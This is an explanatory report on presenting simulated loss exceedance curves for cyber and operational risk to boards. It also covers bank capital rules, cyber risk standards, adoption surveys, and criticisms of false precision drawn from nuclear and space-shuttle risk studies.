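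A loss curve can be hard to read because analysts often draw it on logarithmic axes. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for ordinary axes. If trained scientists struggle with these graphs, some directors will too. Labelling the axis $1m, $10m and $100m instead of using powers of ten should help, as should a small table of the curve's main points.

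Neither matrix experiment included an exceedance curve, so they can't show that a board would understand its risks better after switching.

### What people who report to boards say

Specialists who present these results emphasize language more than graphs. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), James Russell, who leads digital risk management at the oil company BP, says a dollar value makes cyber risk meaningful because everyone understands it. He found it hardest to translate risk quantification vocabulary into terms managers already use. Silas Bartlett, a managing director for cybersecurity at the bank NatWest, says his team began with the board report it wanted and worked backwards to the model.

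Bartlett's colleagues ask how his team can be confident it hasn't made a mistake, since banks have decades of data on credit losses and nothing comparable for cyber attacks. The team responds by changing the assumptions to see what happens if, for example, one is wrong by 10% or a new vulnerability lets an attacker in. Experts supplied every probability and loss range in the invented company's register, so for a register like that, Russell is too optimistic in suggesting that basing findings on real data should help to remove gut feeling and subjective opinion from decisions.

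Insurance boards have used exceedance curves for much longer, and some directors still misread them. Karen Clark, who spent 20 years promoting the curves as head of the modelling firm AIR, says she discovered the confusion when she later worked with insurers' executives and boards. Much of it concerns the "probable maximum loss", the insurers' name for the loss at a chosen probability on the curve. People often wrongly call the 100-year probable maximum loss the "100-year event".

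Each year, a given stretch of coast has a 1% chance of being hit by a storm at least as strong as its 100-year hurricane. The 100-year loss takes account of storms wherever they land. A 100-year hurricane can therefore cost far more than the 100-year loss if it hits where the insurer has the most policies. Artemis, a reinsurance news site, reports Clark's example of Florida, where the 100-year loss was just over $100bn but a category five hurricane striking Miami would cost about $250bn.

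Clark's newer company promotes a competing measure based on such storms, so she has a commercial reason to stress the curve's weaknesses. But the same confusion could arise with the invented company. Its severe incidents cost $143m on average, and about half cost more than $71m. A director could easily mistake its 100-year loss of $73m for the cost of a severe incident.

### Three common misreadings

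Some directors think a 1-in-100-year loss is a century away, although it is as likely this year as in any other. In PropertyCasualty360's *Psych Is Key Factor in Risk Preparedness* (2010), the economist Howard Kunreuther says many people believe a catastrophe won't happen to them, and risk managers have to convince colleagues that one is more likely than they think.

Stating a risk over a longer period can make it easier to take seriously. The invented company's 0.78% annual chance of losing more than $100m becomes about 7.5% over ten years, if the years are independent and equally risky. The ten-year figure is fair to use when considering a safeguard that will last ten years. But it isn't comparable with the board's tolerance of 0.5%, which is annual.

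The format of a probability can change how likely a risk seems. Pighin et al. (2023) describe repeated findings that people judge "1 in 20" to be more likely than "5 in 100", though the size of the effect varies. People also make more mistakes when judging which of two risks is larger if the figures are written as "1 in X", so Sutherland and colleagues gave every probability in their second experiment as a number out of 500. A presenter who switches between formats could make one risk seem more urgent than another without changing any probability. Using the same denominator throughout avoids this.

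A second mistake is to treat a percentile as the worst case, which the name "probable maximum loss" encourages. In PropertyCasualty360's *Karen Clark Discusses Cat Models and Risk Management* (2012), Clark says that actual events frequently surprise insurers by costing more than this "maximum". The invented company has a 1% chance of losing more than $73m in a year, and in the years when it does, it loses about $250m on average. AIR Worldwide (2011) recommends this kind of tail average over a single percentile. But the average can be infinite under a Pareto distribution, and the analyst can then give the chance of losing more than a much larger amount, such as $1bn.

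The third misreading is to mistake the average annual loss for the loss in a typical year. Verisk's *Spreadsheets to Analytics* (2020), a set of slides for risk managers, describes the average annual loss as a long-term average. The invented company's average is $4.0m, but it loses nothing in 62% of years and more than $4.0m in only about 10%. A director who expects to lose $4m every year may decide after three years of little or no loss that the analysts exaggerated.

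### One curve in three sentences

In his draft *Visualizing Risk* (2024), the security practitioner John Benninghoff suggests a single sentence that gives a 5% chance of losing more than $780,000 next year and a 1% chance of losing more than $25m. This is clear, but a director could still mistake $25m for the worst case. It also leaves out what an ordinary year looks like and how much risk the firm will accept.

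For the invented company, three sentences could cover all of this:

> Out of 1,000 possible versions of next year, in about 620 we lose nothing from these three risks. In about 42 we lose more than $10m, which is within the 50 that the board accepts. In about 8 we lose more than $100m, which is above the 5 that the board accepts. The average loss in those 8 is about $300m.

The phrase "possible versions of next year" describes what the simulation does and makes it harder to imagine that the loss is centuries away. The shared denominator lets directors compare 42 with 8, and 8 with 5, without calculation. The average in the last sentence shows them that losses can exceed $100m. Nobody has tested this wording on directors, so an analyst should ask one or two of them to explain it back before the meeting.

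### What to put in the board paper

The paper should start with the decision. Here, the board has to decide whether to spend $1.8m a year on network segmentation, which the analysts expect to halve the frequency of severe incidents. The company's loss curves with and without segmentation should appear on one graph with the risk tolerance curve, next to a table such as this:

| Loss in a year | Highest accepted probability | Now | With segmentation |
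|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10m | 5% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Over $100m | 0.5% | 0.78% | 0.39% |
| Over $1bn | 0.01% | 0.026% | 0.013% |

The text should then explain that, after the average saving, the company would pay about $0.4m a year to reduce the chance of a very large loss. The chance of losing more than $1bn would still be slightly above the company's tolerance, so the board also has to decide whether to accept that. The paper should also name the main alternative, the insurance policy described earlier, and give its net cost.

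The paper should list only the assumptions that could change the decision, because a full list of inputs would make them hard to find. The most important is the 2% annual probability of a severe incident. If that probability is raised by 10% to 2.2%, as in Bartlett's test, the chance of losing more than $100m with segmentation is 0.43%, still within the tolerance. But if the true probability is below about 1.3%, the company already meets the tolerance without segmentation, and if it is above about 2.6%, the company exceeds the tolerance even with segmentation. Directors can discuss whether they believe the probability lies between those figures without knowing anything about simulation.

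The same page should also state two other assumptions. One is that segmentation would halve the frequency of severe incidents, for which the evidence is weak. The other is that losses follow a lognormal distribution. With a Pareto distribution, the company would already be within its tolerance at $100m but further outside it at $1bn.

The paper should also say what the curve leaves out. AIR Worldwide (2018) advises insurance executives to ask their modelling teams which sources of loss the model doesn't cover and what drives the losses it does cover. The invented company's register covers three risks and leaves out harm to customers that the company doesn't have to pay for. A director who knows this can ask for a separate estimate of that harm before voting.

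## How widely is the approach used in cyber and operational risk?

Outside insurance, banks have probably used simulated loss curves the most. For more than a decade, supervisors let some banks use them to set part of their capital, then withdrew the option because the models were complex and their results couldn't be compared. In cyber security, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to simulate. Surveys find many more executives who want a financial figure for the risk than companies that measure it thoroughly.

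### Simulation in bank capital rules

A bank's capital absorbs its losses before depositors and other creditors have to bear them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of national regulators, sets international minimums. Its Basel II rules of 2004 added a requirement for operational risk. The definition in BIS's *Definitions and application* covers losses from failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events, so it includes frauds and computer outages. (BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee.)

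Under Basel II's Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), a bank could calculate this requirement with its own model if its supervisor agreed. The model had to meet a standard comparable to 99.9% confidence over one year. In other words, the bank had to find the loss that it had a 0.1% chance of exceeding in a year, and hold roughly that much capital. The rules didn't prescribe a distribution, but every model had to use four kinds of evidence:

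- the bank's own past losses
- losses at other banks
- scenarios, in which managers and experts estimate the frequency and cost of possible events
- indicators of the bank's business environment and internal controls

A bank's own records rarely help with estimating a loss this rare, because ten years of data have only a 1% chance of containing one. Banks therefore relied heavily on scenarios estimated by experts. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) covers 42 banks that used the AMA or were preparing to. At the 31 that fed scenarios directly into the calculation, scenarios accounted for a median of 55% of the capital figure. According to the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2010), many banks had about 20 times as many scenarios above €10m as actual losses of that size.

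One expert's answer can therefore determine the whole requirement. In the three-risk register, the loss with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded is about $500m, which is the upper bound the estimator gave for a severe incident (2% × 5% = 0.1%). A bank with this register would have to hold about $500m, or twice that if the estimator had said $1bn.

### Why supervisors withdrew the models

The 42 banks agreed on how to model the number of losses, with 93% using a Poisson distribution. They agreed on little else:

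| Modelling choice | What the banks did |
|---|---|
| Number of separate risk categories | One bank used a single category, and four used more than 1,000 |
| Distribution of loss sizes | 31% fitted one distribution to all losses, and 29% fitted separate ones to the body and the tail |
| Dependence between categories | 29% didn't model it, and 40% relied at least partly on expert judgement |
| Median share of capital from scenarios, where used | 33% in North America, 84% in Japan |
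| Loss amount used | 43% subtracted recoveries other than insurance, and 29% subtracted nothing |

Such choices can greatly change the estimated loss. If severe incidents in the register had a 4% annual chance instead of 2%, the 0.1% loss would be about $730m under the lognormal and about $1.25bn under the Pareto, even though both distributions match the expert's interval. Two banks with the same risk and the same expert could therefore hold very different amounts of capital.

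Supervisors knew this, and for several years they tried to narrow the range of methods. The committee's 2010 draft guidelines warned that banks with similar risks could end up with different capital. They also expressed scepticism about models that used the same curve, usually the lognormal, for every category of risk. (The invented company's register does exactly that.)

Banks also had a financial reason to prefer assumptions that gave a low capital figure. The typical AMA bank held operational risk capital equal to 10.8% of its gross income, while the simplest Basel II method required 15%. Some of the difference may have come from better risk management or less risky business, but a supervisor would have struggled to tell how much.

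In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the advanced measurement approach (AMA). Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) said that the AMA's complexity and the variety of internal models had made capital calculations more variable and eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios. FSI's *Operational risk standardised approach* (2019) explains that the committee adopted the replacement in December 2017. The new Basel text took effect on 1 January 2023, though countries have brought it into law at different times.

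### The formula that replaced them

The standardised approach uses no simulation. The current text, published by BIS, starts with a "business indicator", a measure of the bank's size taken from its financial statements. The bank multiplies the first €1bn of this indicator by 12%, the part between €1bn and €30bn by 15%, and anything above that by 18%. The sum is the business indicator component, or BIC. A second factor, the internal loss multiplier, adjusts the BIC for past losses:

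capital = BIC × ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

The loss component (LC) is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss, normally measured over the past ten years. A bank with a business indicator of €5bn has a business indicator component (BIC) of €720m. If its losses average €48m a year, its LC is also €720m, the multiplier is 1 and the bank must hold €720m. One extra loss of €480m would double the ten-year average and raise the requirement to about €894m. Ten years later, that loss would drop out of the average and the requirement would fall again, even if the bank had made no improvements.

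Two banks with the same accounts and losses now get the same capital requirement. But a new safeguard reduces that requirement only after it has reduced recorded losses, which could take decades for rare events. In some countries, it has no effect on the requirement. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* notes that the final rules left the use of loss data to national discretion, and the EU has fixed the loss multiplier at 1.

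The industry had objected to the 2016 proposal partly on these grounds. In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach for Operational Risk*, Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested the proposed formula on hypothetical and realistic cases and found that it didn't respond properly when a bank's risks changed. ORX (2016), an association of banks that works on measuring operational risk, found that three-quarters of the 54 banks it studied would have needed more capital, with a median increase of 33% across the whole sample. ORX's members prefer lower requirements, but ORX also found that, contrary to the committee's own aim, capital as a share of income varied more between banks under the proposed formula than under the existing rules in every region except Australia. A wide spread isn't necessarily wrong, since banks with different risks should hold different amounts.

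ORX also found that an extra €1 of loss could change the loss part of the proposed formula by up to 10%, because losses above certain thresholds counted for more. The committee removed those thresholds from the final version.

### What banks still simulate

The formula sets only the minimum capital requirement that applies to every bank, known as Pillar 1. Under Pillar 2, each bank also assesses how much capital its own risks require, and its supervisor reviews that assessment. The trade-press article *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reported that banks would redeploy their AMA models for Pillar 2, since the formula relies on past data and Pillar 2 assessments must cover future risks. Such models can still influence how much capital a bank holds, but they no longer determine the minimum.

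Scenario analysis also had uses beyond calculating capital. In ORX's study of industry opinion, banks reported significant value from it and from other parts of the AMA process, and ORX worried that the new rules would undermine them. NatWest's model for reporting cyber risk to its board shows that quantification can continue without a capital rule requiring it.

The supervisors' reasons for dropping the AMA apply only partly to other companies. A regulator needs the same risk to produce the same figure at every bank, but a company choosing between network segmentation and an insurance policy can compare two curves built on the same assumptions. The company may also care more about its 100-year loss than its 1,000-year loss. Still, AMA banks didn't converge on a method even with specialist modellers and shared loss data, and most security teams have far fewer resources.

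### Standards for cyber risk

Peters and Eian describe FAIR as one of the most established quantitative frameworks for cyber risk. The FAIR Institute, an association of the method's users, runs conferences and has close ties to software companies. *Announcing Loss Exceedance Charts in the FAIR-U Training App* (Smith, 2018) introduced loss exceedance curves to the official FAIR training tool. Smith was chief technology officer of RiskLens, which provided the tool for free, sold FAIR software and served as the institute's technical adviser.

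The article's example is a company whose cyber insurance covers incidents up to $3.5m. The curve shows a 52% chance of a loss above that amount and a 40% chance of one above $4m, and Smith suggests asking whether managers are comfortable with those odds. But the curve covers only one scenario, so a company that has drawn it has used the method but still doesn't know how likely it is to lose more than $4m from all its cyber risks together.

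The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its IR 8286 series of guidance in 2020 to help organisations put cyber risks in the same enterprise register as their financial, legal and other risks. The register has columns for likelihood, impact and overall exposure, which an organisation can fill in with either categories or numbers. The volume on estimating risk, IR 8286A, describes three-point estimates and Monte Carlo simulation. An organisation that follows the series can therefore produce either a loss curve or a heat map.

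Peters and Eian point out that neither ISO/IEC 27005, the international standard for managing information security risk, nor NIST's SP 800-30 prescribes a single probabilistic method. SP 800-30 includes a five-by-five table that combines likelihood and impact into a level of risk. A security manager who uses a heat map can therefore truthfully tell an auditor that it follows a recognised standard.

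### Commercial tools and insurers' models

Some companies sell software that runs FAIR simulations from a customer's own estimates. Others, such as Zscaler, add a financial figure to a security product, using data the product already has about the customer's systems. Customers of such a product may have a loss curve they never asked for, so a seller's customer count can't be used to measure how many customers use the curve.

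Insurers rely on the curves much more, to set prices and buy reinsurance, and several firms sell them cyber models for these purposes. The EU's Solvency II rules also require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a year's losses with 99.5% confidence. Insurers may still calculate this amount with an approved internal model, an option that banking supervisors withdrew for operational risk.

A company whose insurer uses a loss exceedance curve does not necessarily use one itself. It can buy cyber insurance by answering a security questionnaire and never see the loss distribution used to set the price.

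### What the surveys measure

Published figures on the adoption of cyber risk quantification seldom separate very different levels of use. A company might count as an adopter because its executives like the idea, because it has bought a tool, because an analyst occasionally runs a simulation, or because the results regularly affect what it spends.

The best-known recent figures come from PwC, a consultancy that advises companies on cyber risk and so benefits from demand for quantification. Its *Bridging the gaps to cyber resilience*, the 2025 edition of an annual survey, questioned 4,042 business and technology executives in 77 countries between May and July 2024. Of these, 88% considered measuring cyber risk crucial for prioritising investment, but only 15% said their organisation measured the financial impact to a significant extent. PwC's example of this is extensive quantification with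 automation and extensive reporting.

The 15% refers to companies that measure financial impact extensively, which they could do without drawing loss exceedance curves. A company could qualify by using a single average figure, while one that runs a careful simulation once a year might not. Among organisations that measured risk at all, about seven in ten executives said they used assessments of their security controls, such as whether staff had completed training. Training may reduce risk, but a record of who completed it doesn't give the probability of losing $10m.

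Only 21% of executives in the survey said their organisation usually allocated its cyber budget to its top risks. This suggests that many companies don't consistently act on any ranking of their risks, but it doesn't measure the use of simulation, because a company could allocate its budget this way using a heat map. In 2023 the research firm Gartner reported that, among companies that had adopted cyber risk quantification, 62% had gained credibility or awareness of cyber risk, but only 36% had achieved practical results such as lower risk, savings or influence on a decision.

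The more recent *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (PwC, 2026) surveyed 3,934 leaders in 71 countries between May and July 2026. *Recovery And Insurability* (Hinton, 2026) reports the answers to a question about which five metrics best show that a cyber strategy is reducing risk. Financial exposure or value at risk was in the top five for 43% of 720 chief executives and board members, compared with 38% of 1,819 security leaders. The two groups answered differently worded questions, so the five-point gap is weak evidence that boards want financial figures more than their security teams do.

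Even the 43% is a modest endorsement. Security leaders chose from ten metrics, and if the executives' list was about as long, people picking five at random would have chosen each metric half the time. Financial exposure still ranked third among executives and directors, behind compliance audits and control effectiveness (50%) and recovery time (47%). But directors may want to see value at risk even if their company can't calculate it.

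The earlier 15% and the later 43% don't show growth, because the 15% measures what organisations do and the 43% measures what their leaders value. Both samples also lean towards large companies. In 2026, 36% of respondents worked for companies with revenue of at least $5bn, and smaller companies are less likely to employ anyone who can build a simulation. The share of all companies that regularly use loss curves for cyber decisions is therefore probably well below 15%.

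Individual cases show that large companies can use the approach. At the conference where NatWest described its model, James Russell of BP said that the oil company had managed risk across its business for decades but had only recently applied the practice to cyber security, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But conference speakers tend to be people whose projects have gone well, because companies that tried quantification and gave up have little reason to speak about it.

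Sellers of risk quantification have reasons to publicise both high adoption figures, which suggest to customers that their competitors are ahead, and low ones, which suggest an opportunity. PwC calls the gap between support for quantification and its use "a missed opportunity". A more useful survey would ask companies, including those that had stopped using loss curves, about the last decision they changed because of one.

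### What holds companies back

Data problems are the obstacle executives mention most readily. In the 2025 edition of PwC's survey, 44% of executives named them as a top challenge in quantifying financial impact. Banks eased the same problem by pooling their loss records, but companies are often reluctant to share details of cyber attacks, and firms that hold data on many organisations usually have to keep it confidential. Peters and Eian, for example, trained their prediction model on 952,770 weekly records of machines, but client agreements prevented them from releasing the data. Only 0.134% of those records involved a security incident, and none showed what an incident had cost.

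PwC's respondents also mentioned uncertainty about what to include, legal concerns and distrust of the results. One possible legal concern is that a written estimate could help someone suing the company after a breach. If the company recorded a 2% annual chance of a severe incident in its risk register and rejected a safeguard that would have halved it, a lawyer could argue that the directors knew the danger and chose to save money. A red square on a heat map could also be used against the company, but it is less specific.

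Quantifying risks also takes time. If five experts each spend ten minutes estimating the probability and loss range for each of a company's 100 risks, that takes 83 hours of expert time, not counting discussing disagreements or running the simulation. A workshop could place the same risks on a heat map in a day or two. The company can avoid most of the work by simulating only its largest risks, since a few risks usually produce most of the tail. PwC likewise advises security chiefs to start small with a specific output in mind, and says they don't necessarily need new tools.

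Skills are harder to do without. Someone has to notice when an upper bound is really a worst case, or when two risks share a cause, because a spreadsheet will produce a smooth curve either way. A company that buys a tool instead of hiring an analyst still needs someone who can challenge the tool's results.

The incentives are also weak. Banks that built AMA models could hope for a lower capital requirement. A company with a cyber heat map can already satisfy the main standards without a curve, and the executives and directors PwC surveyed chose compliance most often as their measure of success. A curve may lower the company's insurance price if its insurer trusts the analysis. Otherwise, the work pays for itself only if it leads the company to buy a different safeguard or policy.

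## Are the simulated numbers false precision?

Some executives avoid loss curves because they distrust the figures. In the three-risk register, the 0.78% annual chance of losing more than $100m comes from a few experts' guesses, though it looks like a measurement. A figure has false precision when it is more exact than its evidence supports. Critics also complain that nobody can check such a figure and that managers can adjust it until they like it.

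### Guesses in, guesses out

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven objects that a probability doesn't show how much its author knows. One analyst might put the chance of an outage at 30% after studying ten years of records, and another might say 30% because it felt about right. A simulation treats the two answers identically. Aven wants analysts to report the strength of the evidence next to each probability.

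Ranjan Pal and Bodhibrata Nag, who teach at business schools in the US and India, raised a similar objection about cyber risk in Forbes India in January 2026. They say that companies rarely validate the assumptions behind a precise-looking loss estimate, and that FAIR users struggle to validate their estimates of how likely an event is.

Suppose the expert who gave the severe incident (risk C) a 2% annual probability would have been equally comfortable with 1% or 4%. The simulated 0.78% chance of losing more than $100m could then be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.5%, so its second digit is meaningless and its first is doubtful.

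Advocates of simulation reply that an analyst can show this range. Rougier recommends sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with other values for the probabilities that are hardest to specify. Whether the range matters depends on the decision. The company's tolerance for losses above $100m is 0.5%, which falls within the range, so the analyst can't say whether the company meets it. If the tolerance were 0.1%, every figure in the range would exceed it, and a better estimate wouldn't change the decision.

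Sensitivity analysis covers only the assumptions the analyst thinks to vary. Rougier himself warns that a probabilistic analysis may give the false impression of accounting for all the uncertainty.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the most prominent early test of these arguments. Its analysts used event trees, which follow what could happen after an initial failure, and fault trees, which trace how each safety system could fail. They combined failure rates for the parts to estimate that a reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. The press release said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities.

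Members of Congress had misgivings about the study, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its margins of error. The data were often inadequate, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the analysts hadn't found a good way to quantify failures with a common cause. The executive summary, by far the most widely read part of the study, didn't emphasize these uncertainties enough.

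The commission accepted the findings. Its chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it didn't regard the overall estimate of accident risk as reliable. Its staff could no longer use the study's risk curves to compare nuclear power with other dangers unless they mentioned the wide uncertainty.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the method, however. Lewis and colleagues had called it sound and recommended using it more widely where the data were adequate. The commission agreed, and allowed its staff to use the study's estimates to compare alternative designs, as long as they considered the panel's criticisms. It also told a correspondent that it hadn't withdrawn its support for the study as a whole.

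Comparisons can be more reliable than totals because some errors cancel. If analysts underestimate a valve's failure rate by a factor of three, and a single valve failure would cause an accident in either of two designs, both accident probabilities are too low by the same factor and their ratio is still right. The errors don't cancel if the second design has two independent valves that must both fail, because its accident probability is then too low by a factor of nine.

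Ten weeks after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing coolant. The 1975 study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important risks, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this. The study had pointed to the right kind of accident, although its estimate of the total risk remained in dispute. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's average was probably 12 times too high and its margins of error 13 times too small.

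### Checking a 1% claim

In *The Black Swan* (2007), the former options trader Nassim Taleb argues that the rarer an event is, the less anyone can learn about its probability from past data. Probability estimates are therefore least reliable for rare events, which can also do the most damage.

Suppose a model gives a company a 1% chance each year of losing more than $73m, and a critic thinks the true figure is 5%. Ten years then pass without such a loss. The probability of that is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, if the model is right, and 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, if the critic is right. That makes the outcome only 1.5 times as likely under the model's figure as under the critic's. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should now be about 60% confident in the model.

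It would take 73 quiet years for the evidence to favour the model by a factor of 20, and the company would be very different by then. The dispute over the company's tolerance is even harder to settle. Ten years without a loss above $100m are only 1.03 times more likely if the annual chance is 0.5%, which the company accepts, than if it is 0.78%. Reaching a factor of 20 would take more than a thousand years without such a loss.

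After the Challenger accident of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

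The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger was lost. That record was only 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', so it was weak evidence for choosing between them, even though the estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. The loss on the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate.

There was reason to doubt the managers before the accident. Feynman reports that 121 of almost 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 might be a more reasonable figure for mature rockets. Hot gas had also eroded the shuttle's rubber seals on several flights. Managers took the safe return of those flights as evidence that erosion was acceptable, but the designers had not expected any erosion.

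### What can be checked

A company can test the left end of its curve, where losses are frequent, by comparing the predicted number of outages with the number that happen. It can also test some of the inputs, for example by timing how long its staff take to restore a system from backups. These checks can expose a bad model, but a model that passes them may still be wrong about the tail, because a company can learn little from outages about the cost of a severe incident.

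Pooling similar companies gives more evidence about rare losses. The table shows how well three results would distinguish an annual chance of 1% from one of 5%:

| Result | Probability if the chance is 1% | Probability if the chance is 5% | Which figure it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company has no exceedance in ten years | 90% | 60% | 1%, by a factor of 1.5 |
| One company has exactly one exceedance in ten years | 9% | 32% | 5%, by a factor of 3.4 |
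| At least four of 100 companies have an exceedance in one year | 1.8% | 74% | 5%, by a factor of 40 |

The last row assumes that the companies' losses are independent. Four exceedances in a year are weaker evidence against the model if one software flaw can hit dozens of companies at once.

Banks can test their models of trading losses much faster because they get a result every day. If a bank estimates the loss it has a 1% chance of exceeding in a day, its actual losses should exceed that estimate on two or three of the year's 250 trading days. Under the Basel Committee's rules, supervisors can require a bank to hold more capital if its losses exceed the estimate on five or more days in a year, and they presume the model is wrong if that happens on ten.

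Many of these models failed in 2007 and 2008. In August 2007 David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If daily results followed a bell curve, even a loss of five standard deviations would happen only about once in 14,000 years. The obvious explanation is that the models were wrong, partly because banks had fitted them to a calm period.

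The daily test revealed the failure only after the losses had started. A model can pass for years and then fail when conditions change, and a company that gets one result a year is far less likely to notice in time.

### Scenarios nobody listed

A simulation adds up only the risks on its list. In Forbes India, Pal and Nag describe a bank whose software estimated annual cyber losses of $4m. A review then found that the model had left out more than 300 suppliers with privileged access to the bank's systems. Pal and Nag don't name the bank or give a corrected estimate, so the example shows how an omission can happen but not how much it changes the estimate.

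*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of NASA's experience to recalculate the shuttle's risk at important points in its history. According to a newspaper report quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011), the chance of a catastrophic accident was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. By these figures, even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about ten times too low.

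The reassessed figures come from a model too. If the chance of losing a shuttle really was 1 in 10, the first 24 flights had only an 8% chance of all returning safely. NASA may have been lucky, or the new figures may be somewhat too high.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimated how much of the Space Shuttle's risk an early analyst would have missed. It put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12, using everything NASA later learned. It then reset the risks revealed by the Challenger and Columbia accidents to the low values an analyst might have given them without those accidents. The estimate fell to 1 in 42, which was too low by a factor of 3.5. Just before Challenger's final flight, the gap was about fivefold.

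Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after the accidents. The risk could also rise for outside reasons. Benjamin and colleagues report that after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's insulating foam, to comply with a government directive, more debris struck the shuttle and the estimated risk rose by about 80%.

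The gap varies widely between systems. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the initial failure rate was about ten times what known risks implied for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about three times for the American Atlas rocket. There was almost no gap for Delta, which engineers developed from an earlier rocket whose faults they had mostly fixed.

Benjamin and colleagues also apply the comparison to nuclear power, where the evidence is weaker. They count three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), a rate four times the Reactor Safety Study's prediction. If the prediction had been right, there would still have been a 4% chance of three or more accidents. Chernobyl was also a Soviet design that the American study didn't cover. Without it, the count falls to two, and the chance of two or more accidents would have been 17%.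 On the other hand, they count the three reactors that melted at Fukushima as one accident.

They propose adding a margin for the missing risks. For a mature system that has completed at least 125 operations, the margin can be zero. For new technology developed under significant time pressure, with safety given no higher priority than cost or schedule, it should be about four times the known risk. In the most extreme cases, it can be up to nine times the known risk.

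Adding a margin of four times the known risk would raise the company's 0.78% to 3.9%. No comparable history supports that margin for cyber risk, so it would be another guess, but leaving it out means guessing that the unknown risk is zero. A margin also changes which safeguards look worthwhile, because cash reserves and tested backups help with some disasters that nobody listed, while a fix for one listed flaw may not.

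### Attackers who change their plans

In *Risks of Risk-Based Security* (2007), the security consultant Donn Parker argued that companies can't usefully measure security risk, because it depends on unknown enemies with unknown skills and motives. Cox, the critic of heat maps, made a related objection to the formulas that analysts used for terrorism. Unlike hurricanes, attackers can see some of the defences and choose their targets accordingly, so the probability of an attack isn't a fixed number that an analyst can estimate separately from the defences.

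This could change the value of the access controls discussed earlier, which cost $0.4m a year and were supposed to halve the frequency of both outages and data thefts. If half the thefts they were expected to prevent happen anyway, because the thieves get in through a supplier, the annual saving falls from $0.58m to about $0.41m and the return from 45% to about 3%.

An analyst can include that response by estimating how many thieves would switch. The estimate may be poor, but making it forces the company to think about the supplier. The analyst can also update the probabilities as methods of attack change. Neither step helps when an attacker finds a route that nobody considered, so a curve for deliberate attacks becomes unreliable sooner than one for hurricanes. A heat map has the same problem, since its likelihood scores also depend on assumptions about what attackers will do.

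### Numbers that end the discussion

Some critics worry more about how people use the number than about whether it is right. In *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that companies had built their risk management around records that auditors could check, and that managers could follow every step and still avoid hard questions about how risks were connected. In *Keep It Complex* (2010), the policy researcher Andy Stirling objected to pressing experts for a single answer when the evidence supports several. He wanted advisers to show how their conclusions depended on their assumptions.

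A manager who knows the desired answer can also work backwards from it. To bring the example company within its 0.5% tolerance for losses above $100m, the manager could halve the upper bound for a severe incident from $500m to $250m. Nobody could prove that $250m was wrong, and the curve would look just as scientific to the board.

Something similar happened before the financial crisis with collateralised debt obligations, securities backed by pools of mortgages and other debts. *The Signal and the Noise* (Nate Silver, 2012) reports that the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave those with its top rating a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, and that about 28% of them defaulted. The models had greatly underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell across the country. The banks that assembled the pools also knew how the agencies' models worked, so they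 could adjust a pool until it just qualified for the rating they wanted.

The space shuttle shows that judgement without a formal calculation can produce an even worse number. Feynman quotes a NASA document that contrasted "numerical probability usage" with the "engineering judgment" it associated with crewed flights. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident. Immediately after the accident, a contractor's study put the risk at 1 in 78 per flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The shuttle programme ended with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

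That one success doesn't make probabilistic analysis trustworthy in general. Benjamin and colleagues show that earlier analyses of the shuttle put the risk anywhere from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000, so a manager could have gotten almost any answer by choosing which analyst to use.

Independent review is the best defence against tuning. Lewis and colleagues called peer review the best way to assure the credibility of such complex work, and complained that the Reactor Safety Study was too hard to follow for anyone to review it properly. A company's risk register is much simpler, and if the company records every estimate before running the simulation, an outsider can ask why the upper bound later fell to $250m.

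### The same guesses in a heat map

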